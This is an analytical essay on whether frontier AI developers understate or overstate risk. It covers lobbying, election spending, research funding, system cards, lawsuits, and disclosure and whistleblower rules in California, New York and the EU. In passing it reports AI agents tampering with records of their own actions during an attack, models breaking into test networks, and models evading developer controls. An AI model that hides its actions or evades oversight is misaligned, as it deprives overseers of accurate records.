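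A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

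Those are the rules that produce evidence, so the bill would help or hurt depending on how strong the federal versions were. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whose own bill would require published safety plans and incident reports, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. The bipartisan National Governors Association also asked Congress that month to preserve state authority (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). A company that objects only to inconsistent rules could accept a strong national standard without a floor, so opposing that standard too would show that inconsistency was not its real objection.

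### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its backers include Marc Andreessen, whose firm employs Casado, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it may free up other donors' money for them.

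NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. People from frontier developers funded both sides, so the totals are weak evidence of whether the industry as a whole was resisting regulation, and the choice of targets is better evidence. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. New York's law mostly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

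Casado's firm was therefore helping to defeat the legislator who wrote a law that would supply some of the evidence Casado says is missing. The firm may object to state rules rather than to disclosure, since Leading the Future supports a national framework. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks the aim was to "intimidate" legislators (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Nobody has published internal papers that would establish the motive, but a legislator who watched the Bores race could reasonably conclude that writing such a law was risky.

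If the spending was meant to intimidate, it partly backfired. Many OpenAI employees objected after the Bores race, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many ran in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that the AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won.

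Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities studied corporate influence more broadly and found 27 patterns of it in 100 news articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 (TUN's *Study*). The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This list has the same weakness as evidence of deception as the older lists of tactics.

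### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents.

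Kwon had a fair point about funding. Ethyl's secret consultant inside a labour group shows why undisclosed backers matter, and Musk's company competes with OpenAI. But finding out who funds a critic doesn't require its correspondence with legislators, and a small non-profit may hesitate to campaign if doing so could lead to legal bills. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas are only a moderate marker of a manufactured doubt campaign, because companies in litigation often demand more documents than they need.

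### Supporting rules and opposing them

Shortly before the midterms, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to fund defences for hospitals and water utilities. The watchdog Public Citizen called this hypocrisy. Its director of AI policy, JB Branch, said that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*).

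Branch is right about the logic, and the companies would probably profit from selling the defences. But the charge fits OpenAI, which had resisted SB 53, better than Anthropic, which had supported it. A company can also ask for help while thinking that a particular bill is bad. And hypocrisy about regulation is not manufactured doubt, since the letter drew attention to a danger that the summer's break-ins had already shown to be real.

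Altman's record gives the charge more support. In 2023 he asked the Senate to license powerful models. The Lead's *Are Artificial Intelligence execs more worried about an AI apocalypse* points out that soon afterwards, on a tour of capitals, he said OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if its rules were too strict. Those rules were about to become law, whereas nobody had drafted the licensing rule he had asked for. He withdrew the threat within days.

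Amodei's September 2026 essay makes the more specific proposal of "embedded evaluators", outsiders working within a company who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. This would produce the evidence that Casper and colleagues want. Such a proposal can be good even if it serves the companies' interests. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) considers it reasonable to suspect that the companies want a cosy cartel or hope to forestall outside regulation, but replies that governments rightly regulate other dangerous industries, such as banking and nuclear energy.

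TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, a trade press article, says that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but gives no reason for the refusal. If the report is right, Anthropic turned away a government tester that had found worrying behaviour in an earlier model, while proposing to admit evaluators under a voluntary arrangement. Knowing why Anthropic refused, and whether the institute tested the model later, would help to show how much outside scrutiny the company accepts in practice.

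### Whether extinction is a distraction

Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He compares such talk to Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. He says Musk used the hyperloop to undermine plans for a high-speed railway in California. He also notes that none of the executives who signed the 2023 call for a moratorium on powerful models stopped building them.

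AlgorithmWatch, which published his article, had taken a milder position the year before. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme claims about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

People inside the industry use the distraction argument too. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" in 2023 and said people should discuss privacy and bias (Fortune (2023)). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote a similar essay, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie). So the industry has no single position on extinction risk. Nick Clegg of Meta sounded more like the earlier manufactured doubt campaigns when he compared fears about AI to past panics over bicycles and video games and warned against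 regulating too early (Fortune (2023)).

Calling a risk a distraction assumes that it matters less, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could call the debate about biased hiring software the distraction. Rules such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection can cover both kinds of harm, so legislators do not have to settle the argument first.

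Musk's conduct fits the critics' theory best. He supported SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes, but xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department also sued. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits explain that change more simply than talk of extinction does, and xAI may have had honest objections to the law. Still, a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much would behave this way.

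### Who pays for AI research

Legislators who want independent evidence often turn to universities, where technology companies fund many researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's. The paper is named after Project Whitecoat, in which cigarette makers covertly recruited scientists.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" listed the tenure-track computer scientists at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and searched their published CVs for money from 14 large technology companies. It counted direct grants and awards, and then any financial tie, including a graduate fellowship or an internship years earlier.

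| Researchers | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, share of everyone | Any tie, where known | Any tie, share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| 49 who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The best-known figure, 97 per cent, leaves out 16 people whose CVs gave too little information. The true figure would be 65 per cent if none of them had ties and 98 per cent if all did. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) repeats the 97 per cent as though it covered the whole faculty, along with a figure of 88 per cent for AI researchers. Readers can't check the 88 per cent against the results for each university, because the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the numbers for ethics researchers.

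Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academics. They also say that the four universities are unusually rich and that the benefits of technology companies make the tobacco analogy imperfect. They think money can shift a field without anyone intending it, because researchers propose projects they expect a funder to like, which is close to industrial selection. But the study's broader measure counts a former intern the same as a professor with a large current grant, and the study did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers.

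Evidence about Google's own scientists is more direct. In 2020 the company began reviewing their papers on "sensitive topics", and in at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*. That shows pressure on conclusions, though on employees rather than academics with grants. Google has accepted that funding from a rival can bias research, since it dismissed critical work by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle had funded the group.

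Newer work has not tested whether AI researchers' conclusions vary with their funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the topics that social media researchers studied, not their conclusions. Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of reviews on passive smoking, and someone could do the same with reviews of whether AI models discriminate in hiring or help people build weapons. The study would need to record grants from philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe as well as from companies, since either could attract researchers who already agree with the funder.

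Even researchers who refuse industry funding may depend on the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they want laws that would force companies to open them to academics with no industry ties.

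## How an outsider could tell

Access to AI systems would let academics check what a model can do, but not what its developer believed when it described the model to the public. Supran and Oreskes could compare Exxon's private views with its public claims because they had its internal documents as well as its advertisements. A similar study of AI developers could detect either understatement or exaggeration of risk.

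### The proposed study

The researchers would begin with questions that somebody at the company could have answered at the time, such as how often its model broke into a test network, which tests the company dropped, and what its forecasters expected the following year's model to do.

For each question, the researchers would collect private and public documents from the same company. The private set would include test results, forecasts and messages to executives, and the public set would include system cards, interviews, testimony, sales material and investor filings. The researchers would have to pair each public statement with a private document from the previous three months, so that the company could not easily claim to have changed its mind in between.

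Someone outside the research team would then remove names, dates and letterheads and put every passage into plain wording, because style alone can give away a press release. Two coders would rate how serious and how likely each passage makes the danger sound, from 0 to 10, without knowing which company wrote it or for whom. The result is a subtraction:

gap = average private rating − average public rating

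If a company's private rating of a danger is higher than its public one, the gap is positive and the company understated the danger. A negative gap means it exaggerated. The researchers should calculate the gap separately for each danger and each audience. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's private papers rate its model's hacking ability at 6, while it tells legislators 4 and buyers 8. The gaps are +2 and −2, which average to zero, so the company would look candid even though it misled both audiences.

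Chance can also produce a gap. If either document in a matched pair were equally likely to be the more alarming one, the private document would be more alarming in at least nine of ten pairs about 1 per cent of the time.

A safety team that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a danger to its managers, so the researchers should record who wrote and received each document and what the managers did next. They should also publish their rules for classifying the documents before reading them, and use every relevant document or a random sample, because a selection made by an angry employee would make any company look worse than it is.

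### What public material can already show

Outsiders can already do part of this by comparing what one executive tells senators, investors and customers within a few months, calculating disclosure lags, and checking system cards against later incidents. They can also track changes in a company's promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

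In the 5 February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that out.

Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months.

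The table scores both statements against the signs listed earlier. The scores are judgements.

| Sign | OpenAI on hacking | Anthropic on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Marker: leaders privately believe something else | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Marker: suppressed a bad result | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Marker: changed the standard of proof to suit the result | Possible | Possible |
| Counter-marker: volunteered a damaging result | Partly | Partly |
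| Counter-marker: said in advance which result would stop a release | Partly, but OpenAI decides | Partly, but Anthropic decides |

In its statement, OpenAI accepted a burden of proof that Kehoe's employers refused, since it took precautions against an unproven danger. It gets only "partly" for candour because a high hacking rating also advertises the model. The "possible" is there because the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without protections its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. A company that reads its own rule narrowly when a model reaches the limit may be bending the rule, or may have drafted it badly.

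Anthropic's rating is "possible" because it turned to staff opinion when its tests stopped being reassuring. There is a good innocent explanation, since a test that every new model passes is no longer informative. Admitting that its tests had this problem weakened Anthropic's own conclusion, although it also made the model look more capable. An outsider can't tell from the card how Anthropic chose the 16 staff members, or what they would have told someone who did not employ them.

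Neither company shows a strong marker, but nobody can check the two strongest markers from a system card. The scores should therefore barely change an outsider's view of either company, and they don't show which is more honest. An outsider would need internal records to learn more.

### Lawsuits

Most of the internal records in the older cases came out through lawsuits, and that may happen again. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), a news article from June, reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone and that Florida had just become the first US state to sue the company. Florida's 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Courts had also rejected chatbot makers' attempts to use Section 230, the law that protects websites from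 liability for what their users post.

These cases will mostly produce records about harm to users, because courts order companies to hand over documents relevant to the claim. A suit over a suicide might reveal what OpenAI's tests found about conversations with distressed people, but it is unlikely to reveal the company's forecasts about loss of control. Companies can also settle before the documents become public. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, has already settled.

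The litigation over social media addiction shows what discovery can find. In November 2025 a court unsealed a filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. It quotes Meta's documents on Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey company Nielsen of how stopping Facebook use affected people. Those who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and told staff that news coverage of the company had tainted the findings. One employee insisted privately that the study did show a causal effect, and another compared keeping quiet about the results to the conduct of cigarette makers.

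Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This may be partly true, since people who know they are taking a break from Facebook may expect to feel better and report that they do. But if the method was the problem, Meta could have run a better study and published both. The filing comes from the companies' opponents, who chose which sentences to quote. Even so, no outsider could have learned from Meta's public statements that the study existed, and an AI developer could drop a study just as quietly.

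### What the new laws require

Legislators have begun to demand some of this information without waiting for a lawsuit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check them. The table compares it with New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as they stand in December 2026.

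| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the voluntary code |
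| Misleading statements | Bans them on catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith | Bans them on catastrophic risk | Fines misleading answers to the European Commission's requests |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | The Commission can test models itself or appoint experts |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

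The European fine is the only one likely to worry a large company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer there. An analysis by the California Assembly reports that late changes cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law reports that New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

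Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the New York and California laws by requiring independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53, but the bill's author, Scott Wiener, expects them to return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Congress has been debating federal preemption, which could override all three state laws.

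### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

That exemption is close to the definition of honest doubt, because it requires both sincerity and a reasonable basis. A company spokesman as sincere and overconfident as Fisher would meet only the first requirement. The rule also covers exaggerated risk, so a developer that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors could break it too.

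The rule is narrow in other ways. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The rule doesn't cover misleading remarks about job losses, medical advice or sexualised images. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks the rule faces no fine under it.

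A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a company's safest response is to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable point about interviews, which are voluntary. But large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model, so they can't stay completely silent.

### Incident reports that outsiders cannot read

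Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have counted as "critical safety incidents" under SB 53. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as stolen model files or loss of control that lead to death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify because OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions. The Medicare break-in almost certainly does not, although OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn the Australian government, which was longer than either state's deadline.

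In New York, the reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company can't postpone the deadline by describing its investigation as unfinished, as it might try to do in California, where the period starts when the company "discovers" the incident.

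Neither state will let researchers read the reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's law does the same. Some secrecy is sensible, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. California will send legislators an anonymous annual summary from 2027, but outsiders could not use it to compare an incident with what the company involved had said. It would be better to publish each report after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed.

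The same problem affects the summaries of risks from internal use, which large developers must send California every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These would be the best official source for the proposed study because they cover models that outsiders can't test. SB 53 does help future investigators by requiring a developer that removes information from a document it publishes to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

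### Whistleblowers

Employees can supply records sooner than courts can, if they don't lose their jobs for it. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic risk, but an employee who reasonably expected 49 deaths would not be covered for reporting that risk alone. The protection is also limited to staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear whether this means most technical staff or a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often use them to test models.

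Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law requires employees to show too much. The threshold is high, but an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. If the employee shows that reporting the danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

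A protection that covers every employee is more useful for detecting manufactured doubt. California already protected staff who report a breach of the law, and SB 53 made misleading statements about catastrophic risk a breach. An engineer who sees the chief executive contradict the company's own tests can therefore take the evidence to the attorney general. Taking it to a journalist is riskier, because SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.

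New York's final AI safety law has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap, since the Institute for Law & AI notes that it already covers contractors and dangers to even a single person. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and this protection can extend to their relatives.

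### Outsiders on the inside

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could read a company's internal forecasts on the day they were written and compare them with that week's press releases. How much they could find and report would depend on the terms they work under. Ethyl could veto the Bureau of Mines' reports, and OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood could examine.

A trustworthy evaluator would choose which records to examine, need approval to publish only for security reasons, and keep the job after an unwelcome report. Someone other than the developer should hire the evaluator, because otherwise a company could pick people who already agree with it, as the drug companies did when they funded Morganroth. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended a safe harbour for outside evaluators, which would protect them from legal action or loss of access when they test in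 good faith.

Independent checks may be hard to arrange in a small field, because developers often want to hire the people best able to check them. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one contributor now works for Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser works for OpenAI. These jobs don't make its recommendations wrong.

Audits like those in Illinois can establish whether a company followed its framework, but the company wrote the framework, and a vague one is easy to follow. An audit would not find a private forecast that contradicted a speech unless the auditor could ask for forecasts.

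The European Commission already has that kind of power. It can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It must keep business secrets confidential, so it could run the proposed study itself more easily than it could share the files with academics. California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

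### Searching for euphemisms

Once records become public, researchers have to find the important pages among millions. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool for searching archives from the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries, including a library of about 150 million pages.

Companies rarely use the words an outsider would search for, so INDRA offers three kinds of search. The first matches meaning, so a query about "phthalate migration" finds a memo that mentions only "plasticizer leaching". The second matches exact words, which helps once a researcher knows a company's code words. Cigarette makers, for example, wrote "YAS" for "young adult smoker", itself a euphemism for teenagers. The third lists every appearance of a phrase with the words around it. Searching for "please destroy" or "sleeping dogs" shows which subjects a company wanted to keep quiet.

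Akselrad and Proctor tried the third method on 241 Exxon documents, in which the word "climate" appeared 1,547 times. In the employee magazines from 1931 to 1991, it never referred to a planet-wide system. In the 1990s the magazines began to dispute global warming, and in November 1997 *Exxon Today* told staff that the link to fossil fuels was "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty". Exxon was therefore telling its refinery workers much the same thing newspaper readers were hearing, while its own scientists published the opposite. The tool also found no use of "anthropogenic", meaning caused by humans, in any of the oil companies' magazines, but this is weaker evidence because a magazine for refinery workers might avoid the word anyway.

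A researcher who searched an AI company's files only for "attack" or "escape" could miss an incident that staff had filed as a configuration error. A search by meaning could find those records, and a phrase search could show whether the milder name replaced a blunter one after lawyers became involved. INDRA runs on Anthropic's Claude model, which would be an awkward choice for reading Anthropic's own documents, but its phrase searches use no language model, so researchers could use them to check the results.

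### When the incriminating document is missing

A company may have understated risk even if a search of its documents finds nothing incriminating, because its staff may have avoided writing the evidence down or removed it. Tobacco industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing", and an official of the Tobacco Institute told trainees, "when you leave here, let it stay here." Akselrad and Proctor also warn of memos written with a future court case in mind. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability.

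A search that finds no incriminating documents is more reassuring if it would probably have found them in a real campaign. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a campaign is 30 per cent likely, and that an honest company would have a document that looks incriminating 1 per cent of the time. If the search would find such a document in 95 per cent of campaigns, finding none should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If it would succeed in only 40 per cent, because of careful lawyers and missing files, the estimate should fall only to about 21 per cent. In both cases the empty search is evidence in the company's favour. Treating it as proof of a cover-up would make the accusation impossible to disprove.

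Researchers have a better chance of detecting understated risk if they ask for records that a company should have even if nobody there was careful. AI developers have unusually many of these records because computers log test runs automatically. Anthropic, for example, used its logs to find break-ins months after the first one happened. If a company can produce the logs for every test except those on one dangerous ability, the gap is a warning sign, and the company should have to explain it.
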